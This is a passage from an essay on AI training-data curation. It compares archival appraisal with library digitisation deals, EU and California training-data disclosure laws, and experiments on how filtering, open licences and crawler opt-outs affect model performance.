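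OpenAI has a more direct role at Oxford, where it funds a Bodleian Libraries pilot that began in February 2025. The pilot is testing ways to digitize parts of a collection of about 14 million printed items. The libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes work on faster scanning, automatic transcription and cataloguing, search, and an audit of what the libraries could digitize. Staff have made about 125,000 images of old dissertations and created 429,000 files from catalogue cards.

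The libraries plan to keep specialist cataloguers involved in any automated process. They are also comparing older text-recognition software with models such as those in ChatGPT, so they are evaluating one of their funder's products. An outside check would be useful, although the funding does not make the results wrong.

Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* dates the dissertations from 1498 to 1884, but the project page dates them to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The difference could matter because some twentieth-century theses may still be under copyright.

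The project page does not specify whether OpenAI may train on the scans. The Bodleian has separately begun work on a policy on how it wants others to use its collections in AI, according to *AI And Open Collections*. OpenAI's wider programme includes 15 research institutions, according to the University of Oxford.

HathiTrust has chosen a funder outside the AI industry. In August 2026, it announced a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation to develop search tools and provide book data for academic and other non-commercial uses, including specialized language models. Its partners on the project are Northeastern University's library and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to benefit the public. HathiTrust will suspend funding for its separate research centre at the end of 2026 and plans to take over the centre's data-analysis services (HathiTrust's *HTRC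 Transition FAQ*).

| Project | Outside support | Stated terms for using the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's Institutional Books | Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI | Non-commercial licence at first release |
| Bodleian pilot | OpenAI | Online access for readers; no stated rule on AI training |
| HathiTrust's new service | Mellon Foundation | Academic and non-commercial use |

### Who sets the terms

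A library can own a book and still have limited control over its digital copy. *The Public Interest Corpus*, a report by the nonprofit Authors Alliance on how libraries could supply books for AI, found that agreements under the Google Books project had sometimes restricted libraries' later services more than necessary. It recommends that libraries coordinate their dealings with commercial scanning partners. A group of 200 libraries could refuse an unfavorable clause more easily than one library that badly needs its books scanned.

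The terms also affect which developers benefit. Google already stores the Harvard scans in its system, so a non-commercial licence probably restricts smaller companies more than Google. Dropping the condition would help those smaller companies, but it would also let the largest developers use the libraries' improved text without giving anything back. In *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston want some of the AI community's effort to return to the libraries. Their licence can encourage this but does not guarantee it, and copyright gives them no further control over public-domain books.

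*The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole countries. South Korean musicians reach a huge audience through foreign platforms, but the platforms' owners decide how algorithms rank and circulate the songs. Noh argues that societies that do not govern their own cultural data will have to accept an architecture built on other people's terms. The comparison with libraries is imperfect because a library can negotiate before it hands over a scan, while a platform can change its ranking at any time.

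Libraries have not always used that opportunity. *Memory Institutions Meet AI* (Famularo and Denton, 2023) observes that galleries, libraries, archives and museums had treated open data as good in itself, although developers could use it in AI systems with harmful effects. Openness is now also causing practical problems for some institutions, as crawlers distort their visitor statistics or slow down their websites.

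CENL, the joint association of Europe's national libraries, is trying to find out what its members have agreed to. In July 2026, in *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), it asked each library for one coordinated reply about its text datasets and their relationship to commercial and non-commercial models. Lu, Ridge and colleagues (2026) released early results in September in *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries*, and CENL plans a white paper on how the libraries create, publish and govern such datasets. A shared account of existing agreements would help the next library that receives an offer, because it could ask for the best terms another library had obtained.

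### Why data work earns little credit

All these arrangements need people willing to do the work. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed AI practitioners and found that data work had low status. Jernite and colleagues cite this study when they describe dataset research as "under-valued and de-glamorised".

They suggest that researchers pay more attention to a model's design and training procedure because these seem more closely connected to progress. With language models, the connection between data and progress is especially hard to see. One team may choose the pretraining data, another may train the model, and a third may adapt it for a medical chatbot. If the chatbot improves, few people will credit whoever found a good source of Yoruba text two years earlier.

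A data worker's successes also often go unnoticed, such as leaving a résumé out of a dataset or recording a licence correctly. Conferences such as NeurIPS have helped somewhat by publishing dataset papers. But researchers get credit for such a paper when they release the dataset, and may get no more for answering removal requests five years later.

Scholars from the arts, humanities and social sciences have reported similar problems when working with scientists and engineers. In a 2024 study cited by Cushing and colleagues, they complained of mismatched rewards, too little time and few chances to lead. Technical teams often ask them for advice on a narrow point after settling the project's direction. An archivist who joins after the crawl has finished can describe the dataset but cannot change its contents.

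This is not true everywhere. Cushing and colleagues mention a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has deliberately hired humanities scholars, who play an important part in evaluating its data and refining its models. Harvard Law School's Institutional Data Initiative lists seven staff, four of them engineers, who turn library collections into usable data. These are close to the full-time posts that Jo and Gebru wanted. HathiTrust's new grant will also pay for such work, but only for five years, and the project is also meant to find a way to fund its services after that.

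## What training-data disclosure laws require

Grants and conference rules can encourage people to document their data, but developers can ignore both. The European Union and California now require some description of training data. The EU mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and California wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems. Neither took its rules from archival practice, but these are the main binding rules on describing training data, so it is useful to compare them with archival records. A careful archivist writes down where a collection came from, how large it is, what staff removed and why they kept the rest.

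### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including free and open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which covers every stage of training. Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

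The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If they cannot recover some of the information, they must state and justify the gap, much as archivists do when they cannot fully trace a collection's history. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

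The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages from its own crawling | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; dates; a description of the content; the main websites |
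| Data from its users | Whether it used any, and which services the data came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market; a description of any others |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the provider used in the same medium. A provider that built a mix like Olmo 3's entirely from public datasets would have to name Common Crawl but not Wikipedia.

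A provider that crawls the web itself must list the top 10% of the websites it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. A company that crawled two million sites would list 200,000. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer, so it would list 1,000 from the same crawl. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell owners of unlisted sites on request whether they used protected works from those sites. A provider that takes its web pages from Common Crawl must name that dataset but does not have to list any websites.

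The provider reports size by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box for text covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Danish Dynaword, with 4.8 billion, would fall in the same box as a dataset 2,000 times larger. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes these ranges and argues for precise figures on size, composition and provenance.

Providers have to disclose least about how they select training data. They describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but according to the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part. Otherwise, the Commission deliberately kept "the precise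 manner in which providers curate the data" confidential.

If OpenAI had filled in this form for WebText, it would have had to publish the dates of its crawl and a list of the main websites. It could probably have left out the Reddit upvote rule, which determined what entered the dataset.

### California's AB 2013

California's training-data transparency act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It aims to let consumers compare systems, according to a legislative analysis cited in Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The act covers developers who make generative AI available to the public in California, including those who substantially modify someone else's system. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* gives shopping assistants and virtual try-on features as examples of systems the act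 may cover. According to BillTrack50, the act exempts some systems used for security, aircraft operations and national security.

Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) counts twelve categories of required information, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted, private or synthetic material. Two of the categories, how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and what any cleaning was meant to achieve, are closer to the reasons an archivist would give than most of the EU form is. But a developer could cover each in one sentence of a high-level summary.

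AB 2013 sets no fines of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. Grok's developer, xAI, is challenging the act in court. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

### What developers have published

According to Orr, OpenAI's California disclosure names its sources only by type: public internet material, datasets licensed from other organizations, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. This is about as detailed as an archivist describing a collection as "letters, some bought and some donated". OpenAI does not tell copyright holders whether it used their work, or say whether it captured private information. Readers also cannot use such disclosures to compare how different datasets might affect particular groups of people.

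The EU form requires more, but the largest developers were slow to fill it in. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries. The duty already applied, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

Several of these companies had published summaries by August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 of the 39 summaries its researchers had found. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

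| Item on the EU form | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Google published one summary for a whole family; Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones |
| Public datasets | Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version |
| Websites crawled | No provider listed them |
| Names of crawlers | Some providers, including Mistral, left them out |
| Dates | Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date |
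| Removal of illegal content | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method; xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material |

Common Crawl periodically releases new versions, so a publisher could search the right one for its own pages if a developer disclosed which version it had used. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the researchers found nothing in Anthropic's summary identifying the sites it had scraped. Anthropic's wording about dates also makes it unclear when the company collected the remaining data.

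The grades depend on the researchers' method and their reading of the law. For example, they counted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as lacking a summary, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna. They acknowledge that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it built Sol from Luna. The missing website lists are a clearer failure, because the form requires them from providers that do their own crawling.

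The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the training-data form. A company that does not answer will get a second request and can then be fined. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries, about twice as many as in early August, but still reported vague and incomplete information.

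### Orr's case for disclosing reasons

Orr argues that even a complete list of sources would not be enough to hold developers accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset, but not why the developer included it or how people could contest that decision. Developers make many of these decisions as they go, then describe them as an orderly process. A reader of that account may not realize that the developers could have chosen differently.

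Orr gives web crawling as an example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A new blog with few links to it may therefore never reach the filters, and even a full record of rejected pages would not include it.

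The EU form supports Orr's argument because the Commission chose to keep most data selection practices confidential. An archivist's appraisal note would explain selection choices, but archivists don't have to write one, so Orr is asking developers to meet the standard of a rigorous archive.

A photographer who wants to know if a developer copied her portfolio needs the list of websites, but not the developer's reasons for choosing them. Researchers studying bias need both, because they cannot check the stated reasons without knowing what the developer kept.

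*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares disclosure rules with nutrition labels and identifies three ways the rules can fail. First, they may not require the information needed to meet their aims. One aim of the EU summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, but they cannot do this well without knowing what the filters removed. Second, officials may not enforce the rules. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. Third, even an accurate disclosure may change nothing if few people can act on it.

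### Trade secrets and cost

xAI argues that California's AB 2013 violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and compelling it to speak. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* notes that the act does not explicitly let developers withhold trade secrets, although it does not override their existing protection under California law.

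The argument for secrecy is strongest for the exact proportions of a training mix and the settings of its filters. A developer may have spent a lot on experiments to find them, and a competitor could copy the results for free. The EU form accommodates this concern by not requiring providers to disclose the exact mix. The argument is weaker for the names of public websites, which competitors can crawl too. Developers could also explain some exclusions without revealing much of value to competitors, such as dropping a language because nobody on the team could read it.

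Companies also fear lawsuits, and Orr thinks copyright cases have encouraged secrecy. This motive is understandable, but it is different from protecting a trade secret, and it is strongest where a copyright holder most needs the information.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies can afford to comply, since small teams already have. They reviewed five early summaries, mainly from open-source developers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Swiss AI, got the top grade throughout.

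This is good evidence that filling in the form need not be expensive. It is weaker evidence for companies that kept poor records while collecting their data, because they would first have to reconstruct what they did. Open-source developers who planned to publish their sources anyway have less to lose by naming them. The large companies' main objection is therefore more likely to be the risk of disclosing their sources than the cost of filling in the form.

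### AB 412 and lists of copyrighted works

California lawmakers have also considered AB 412, a bill that would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. In June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt that compliance would be practically impossible. Developers would have to list every registered work they used, but the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. Owners can register some works, such as proprietary software, without letting the public see a copy. A poem posted to a web forum may have no sign of who owns it or whether it is registered.

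Mullin also objects that the bill would apply to hobbyists, nonprofits and open-source projects, although amendments have exempted universities and government bodies. Large companies could hire lawyers and compliance staff, while some small developers would give up. Mullin adds that copyright owners can already sue, and that lawmakers should wait for the courts to decide when training is fair use.

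The point about registration is convincing. A developer with a perfect record of where it found the poem would still not know its copyright status. Even the Data Provenance Initiative, which traced licences by hand, could not find one for many datasets. The point about lawsuits is weaker, because copyright owners need some evidence that a developer used their work before they can sue. The forum poet, unlike a large publisher, probably can't pay someone to look for it.

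Mullin's main objection does not apply to lists of sources. An archivist can describe a box of letters from 50 people without finding out who now owns the copyright in each one. Similarly, a developer that kept its crawl records could publish the addresses and dates of the pages it used, and copyright owners could search the list for their own work.

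## Careful collection at large scale: cost and model performance

A developer that kept good records can list its sources quickly, but judging the material takes much longer. Spending one minute on each of the 8 million documents in WebText, a very small dataset by current standards, would take about 133,000 hours, or 67 working years of 2,000 hours each. At $25 an hour, the lowest rate paid to annotators in the 2024 audit of website restrictions, the wages would be about $3.3 million. A large technology company could easily pay this, but most university departments could not.

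Spending a minute on each document also achieves little, because a reviewer can notice an advertisement or a phone number in that time but cannot find out who wrote the page or whether the writer would object to its use.

### Judging sources instead of documents

Judging whole sources, as archivists often do, saves time if the sources are large enough. Spending an hour on each source takes less time than spending a minute on each document if the sources average more than 60 documents, and most large websites contain far more.

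Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) worked largely in this way in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, and looked for material in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. For speech, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, then used software to transcribe 1.1 million videos from them. The videos last more than 470,000 hours, so one person would need 235 working years to watch them all, but only about one year to spend an hour on each channel.

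Kandpal and colleagues used a program to search 52 releases of Common Crawl for web pages with signs of a Creative Commons licence. This method also finds pages that have an openly licensed photograph next to ordinary copyrighted text, so they checked the 1,000 websites with the most content by hand and kept only those that put all their content under such a licence. They also rejected some existing datasets, including a collection of YouTube transcripts, because people sometimes repost others' work under a licence they have no right to grant.

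This kind of review can miss small websites if reviewers start with the largest ones. Approving a source also means accepting its worst pages, unless another check catches them. Kandpal and colleagues used classifiers to remove toxic text and a pattern search to mask email addresses and phone numbers. This division of work is similar to Hoover's, except that software, not processing staff, goes through the documents.

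### "More Product, Less Process"

Archivists face the same pressure on their time. In *Processing Decisions for Manuscripts & Archives*, a survey by the Association of Research Libraries, estimates of the time needed to process a collection included one hour per box and 40 hours per linear foot for work on individual items. New York's 110,000 cubic feet of hospital patient files would take 55 working years to process at one hour per cubic foot, and 2,200 at 40 hours, assuming that a linear foot of files fills about a cubic foot.

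According to Greene (2010), in *MPLP*, two-thirds of US repositories in 2004 had backlogs amounting to a third of their collections. Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner responded in 2005 with an article called "More Product, Less Process". They argued that archives exist so that people can use the records, and that a quick, basic description of every collection serves users better than a polished description of a few. They recommended that archivists, by default, stop removing staples and paper clips, replacing folders in good condition, photocopying newspaper clippings and writing elaborate essays about each collection. Archivists could still do this work for an exceptional collection.

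*Getting More for Less* (2006) reports that the University of Montana at Missoula reduced its processing time and backlog with an approach largely inspired by the article. This is encouraging, but it is one institution's account of its own experiment. The method quickly became popular. Greene cites a 2009 survey of an archivists' email list, where roughly 80% of respondents worked at repositories that had adopted it. The survey had only 156 responses, and people interested in the method were probably more likely to reply. Van Ness (2010) describes the discussion at professional meetings as "mostly adulatory", with criticism largely confined to blogs and email lists.

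Greene later applied the same reasoning to appraisal. Modern collections are too large for archivists to judge every item, or often even every file, so Greene recommended deciding in advance which creators and series of records matter, then visiting the home or office, asking questions and checking some sample folders. Greene found that this took less time than appraisal during processing, but the evidence was an informal comparison at the Minnesota Historical Society.

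Greene also describes appraisal less favorably than Jo and Gebru do. In Greene's experience, many repositories accept whatever a donor offers and leave the sorting for later. A survey of Canadian archivists found that 74% used intuition as one of their methods, while 47% said their institution had a formal appraisal strategy. One respondent defended intuition as something archivists gain after years of practice, which may be true, but engineers can't learn it from a manual.

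Developers should also be cautious about Greene's advice on confidential documents. Archivists often read item by item because they feel responsible for finding every such document, and Greene counts this among the habits that create backlogs. Missing one medical letter may be a tolerable risk when a few researchers a year open the box in a supervised reading room. The risk is greater in a public dataset, because anyone can copy it and a model trained on it may learn to repeat the letter. Developers can choose whole sources, as Greene recommends, but they still need some way to search the documents for private information.

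### Web archives and "collections as data"

Web archivists have also largely stopped judging pages individually. They use crawlers, much as AI developers do, and the Schlesinger Library chose breadth over depth for its #MeToo project. But web archives keep the address and date of each page and try to preserve its appearance. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can show a page from 2016 with its headings and links, while a typical pretraining dataset keeps only the main text. The scale of collection alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of all this context.

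Archivists and machine-learning researchers have begun to take an interest in each other's work. Sagot (2024) gave the closing keynote, *Language Model Training Data*, at the 2024 Web Archiving Conference in Paris, to an audience whose own collections could be used to train language models.

Libraries, archives and museums have also begun to prepare their digital holdings for analysis by computer, an approach called "collections as data". The *Vancouver Statement on Collections as Data* (2023) says that institutions large and small have invested in responsible computational use of their holdings. The University of Alberta's library, for example, gave researchers files of old Canadian newspapers for a study of how the press covered the 1918 influenza pandemic. The library hadn't foreseen that study, but it had marked up the newspapers in the hope that computational researchers would eventually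 use them.

Some archivists object to the whole approach. *Against Archival Collections as Data* (Caswell, 2023) starts from the principle of archival provenance. Archivists explain the context of records in prose, which Caswell thinks can't fit into a spreadsheet. Turning these explanations into data points lets researchers compare many collections and make larger claims, but the claims are less reliable because the context is lost. Data points also can't convey the grief or joy in some records. Caswell prefers stories to data points, and wants archivists to work more slowly and build lasting relationships with the communities that records come from.

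The objection is too broad if it covers every computational use, because a researcher who counts words in dated newspapers can go back and read the articles. It is much stronger against pretraining. A developer who adds an archive's letters to a web corpus will usually leave out the finding aid, and the model's users can't go back to the box the letters came from. Caswell gives a reason to keep some records out of training data but doesn't explain how developers should choose the billions of documents they do use.

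Julia Corrin, an archivist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a more practical complaint in a statement for the same 2023 meeting. Staff who build a special dataset have less time for the backlog and for readers already waiting, and the dataset may never find any users. Researchers who receive a finished dataset may also overlook the choices behind it, including what the archive collected and what it digitized. Corrin would rather have archivists take part in the research and get credit as co-authors. This would help with a historian's project but is hard to imagine for a model that draws on thousands of collections.

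### Three aims of curation

Machine-learning researchers use "curation" for work with quite different aims. Some want higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Others want sources that they may lawfully use, or whose owners have agreed. A third aim is to represent people fairly. These aims can lead to different decisions about the same document:

| Example | For higher scores | For lawful or consented sources | For fair representation |
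|---|---|---|---|
| Medical article whose publisher bars AI crawlers | Keep | Remove | Depends on whose health it covers |
| US patent | Keep a limited number, because the wording is unusual | Keep | Adds little everyday language |
| Conversation in a minority dialect, recorded with consent | A quality filter may remove it | Keep | Keep |

An experiment that measures only benchmark scores can show that a quality filter works without showing that requiring permission or fair representation would do little harm to model performance. The filter removes the pages that seem least useful, whereas an opt-out removes whatever the owner wants to withhold, which may include the best medical writing on the web.

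### Does filtering improve a model?

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models from scratch for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They varied the age of the data, the mix of sources and the filters for quality and toxicity, in what was then the largest published study of its kind. Filtering involved a trade-off between benchmark scores and the risk of toxic output, so developers choosing a filter have to decide which matters more. The researchers could not predict a filter's effect from the characteristics of the text. Training on varied sources, such as books and web pages, improved the models.

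More recent experiments disagree about whether developers should filter for quality at all. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared filtered web text with a random sample, using 172 billion tokens for each model, and found that the filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tasks. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that in German, where developers have less text to choose from, training several times on a small, high-quality selection consistently beat training once on a larger, less filtered mixture. The models were still improving after seven passes through the smallest selection.

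Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that "the best data filter is no data filter" when a developer has enough computing power. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
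| Not too much repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three above | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier and removes duplicates | 2.1% |

They trained models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections. For the smallest model, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking four of the filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five.

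They also added deliberately bad text, including random strings of letters and web pages with their words in random order. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from which words appeared together. For example, shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" near "Paris".

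The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the experiments allowed different amounts of training. Suppose a filter picks the best 100 pages from a pool of 1,000. A developer who can show a model only 100 pages should use the filter. A developer who can show it 10,000 pages, counting repeats, must choose between showing the best pages 100 times each and showing every page ten times, and the other 900 pages may contain something new. *TBDFiltering* is close to the first situation. The German experiment repeated only the filtered text, so it didn't test whether the larger mixture would have given better results after several passes.

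For now, most developers are probably closer to the German situation. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl may overtake its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the estimated crossing point is about 160,000 times higher than that. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest sample in the experiments had 10 billion tokens.

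If the prediction holds, developers with enough computing power could keep text in minority dialects without losing accuracy, which would weaken one excuse for filtering it out. But without the filters, they would also keep slurs, people's résumés and articles whose publishers had opted out. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted fairly clean text, so their results do not show what else the models might repeat.

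### The price of open licences

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether openly licensed text could replace ordinary web text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, keeping everything else the same. On every benchmark, the model trained on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile beat the models trained on three earlier collections of open text, including KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents.

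The comparison with unlicensed text was more mixed. FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, gave the best results on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on tests of school science and academic knowledge, but much worse on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues link one of its weak scores to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports. Scientists and governments often publish under open licences, but few people use them for posts about their hobbies.

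The researchers also trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens outperformed models trained with similar amounts of compute, including the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and was especially good at programming. The other was competitive with Llama 2, but it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers had to use some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. Most of the models used for comparison dated from 2023 or early 2024, and Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The results show that open text can produce a useful model, but they don't show that there is enough of it to match the largest training runs.

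In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared nine datasets, three of them permissively licensed, using one training recipe and 11 tests. The English part of Common Corpus was the weakest of all nine. The Common Pile mixture did better but still trailed the strongest web datasets. The third permissively licensed dataset, introduced in *MixtureVitae* (2025), adds a lot of synthetic text to sources with permissive licences. The smallest models trained on it ranked near the bottom, but at 1.7 billion parameters its average score was close to that of FineWeb-Edu, whose text has mixed or unspecified licences.

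| Accuracy with 1.7 billion parameters | MixtureVitae | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of the other nine tests | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score about 0.25 on the exam questions and 0.20 on the common-sense questions, so the FineWeb-Edu model had learned almost nothing useful for either. MixtureVitae contains many instructions and worked problems, which probably helped with these formats. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that "licensing status alone is not predictive of performance". The choice of tests also matters, because FineWeb-Edu wins if two of them are left out.

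MixtureVitae also has a looser standard for permission than the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues tried to keep synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it isn't settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. A developer can therefore get a better score from "permissive" data partly by accepting more legal doubt.

A smaller experiment measured how a licence rule affected accuracy on a single task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on 1,431 permissively licensed articles with one fine-tuned on all 2,657. The model trained on the licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a likely range of 0.3 to 2.1 points. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have picked it for its result. But the licensed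 set was little more than half the size of the full set, so some of the loss may come from having fewer examples.

Languages other than English have less open text to choose from. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as Danish Dynaword but only about 1% of the 15 trillion used for one recent open model. The paper describes getting consent from the original authors as infeasible at web scale. An open licence is weaker than consent, since someone who chose one in 2010 probably did not have language models in mind. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying authors would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

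### Removing websites that opt out

Another approach is to start from the ordinary web and remove sites whose owners object. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this with FineWeb-Edu. They removed documents from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the sites had allowed crawling when Common Crawl visited. This reduced the dataset by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered datasets, and another on a filtered version that also excluded 1,158 news publishers.

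| Training text | Average of ten tests | Average without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Opted-out sites removed | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| All listed news publishers removed too | 42.6% | 41.4% |

The model trained without the opted-out sites scores slightly higher in the first column only because of WinoGrande, a test in which a model works out what a word refers to. Without that test, the same model scores slightly lower, as calculated here from the published scores. These differences are too small to matter. Models this small also score close to chance on some of the tests, so the averages might hide a loss that a larger model would show.

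Fan and colleagues did find that removing the opted-out sites made the model worse at using facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately false claims. They also continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, with and without the opted-out medical sites. Adding those sites raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science. After a much shorter training run, adding the sites had slightly lowered the biomedical research score, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A hospital would still have good reason to check a model trained without these sites before using it.

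The opt-outs also left some of the publishers' text in the data. The share of documents containing a 50-word match with a *New York Times* article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, often because other websites had republished the articles. Fan and colleagues think this copying helps explain why losing the news sites did so little harm. A stricter developer would also have to search for the copies, and removing them might harm the model more.

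The model trained on permitted pages reproduced somewhat shorter passages from the newspaper than the model trained on everything. It also answered 27.5% of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model. Fan and colleagues treat this difference as a loss of knowledge, but with 1,000 questions it could easily be due to chance.

### The Apertus models

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, used the same approach for two much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. They applied site owners' January 2025 restrictions to older crawls, and filtered out toxic text and personal information. They also left some tokens out of the calculation of the model's errors during training, which largely prevented the model from reproducing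 text word for word, even text it had seen 128 times.

Apertus did well on multilingual tests. Its developers say in one place that the models are the strongest fully open ones on those tests, and in another that they come close to the best. By either account, a developer can respect opt-outs and still train a capable model at this size.

It is harder to say how much the restrictions reduced the model's performance, because the developers did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the removed pages included. They also changed the model's design and training method in ways that improved efficiency by 30–40% in smaller experiments, which could have made up for a loss from the data. Fan and colleagues' matched models are therefore better evidence of the effect, although they are far smaller. More website owners have barred crawlers since January 2025, so a new dataset built under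 the same rule would probably lose more text.

### Measuring fair representation

None of these results shows that a model works equally well for everyone, because a serious failure for a small group can leave the average almost unchanged. If a group's questions make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 70% to 50%, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. Some of the differences that Fan and colleagues reasonably treated as negligible were at least that large.

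Rules about permission can also change who appears in a dataset. The Common Pile has few personal blogs because its rule left most bloggers out. When Fan and colleagues removed opted-out sites instead, the share of blogs rose, probably because publishers are more likely than individuals to bar crawlers, and bloggers were kept in without being asked. Neither rule was meant to produce a fair mix of people. Likewise, the number of languages in Apertus does not show how much text each has, or whether its speakers had any say in the choice.

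*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) compared two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. One was trained on curated data and the other on uncurated data. The study tested whether either version linked men's works more strongly than women's to words such as "masterpiece", using 743 artworks from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Neither version showed a significant difference between men's and women's works. But artist gender, medium, period and shape together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, and Singh and colleagues consider the measure too coarse to prove that the models are fair.

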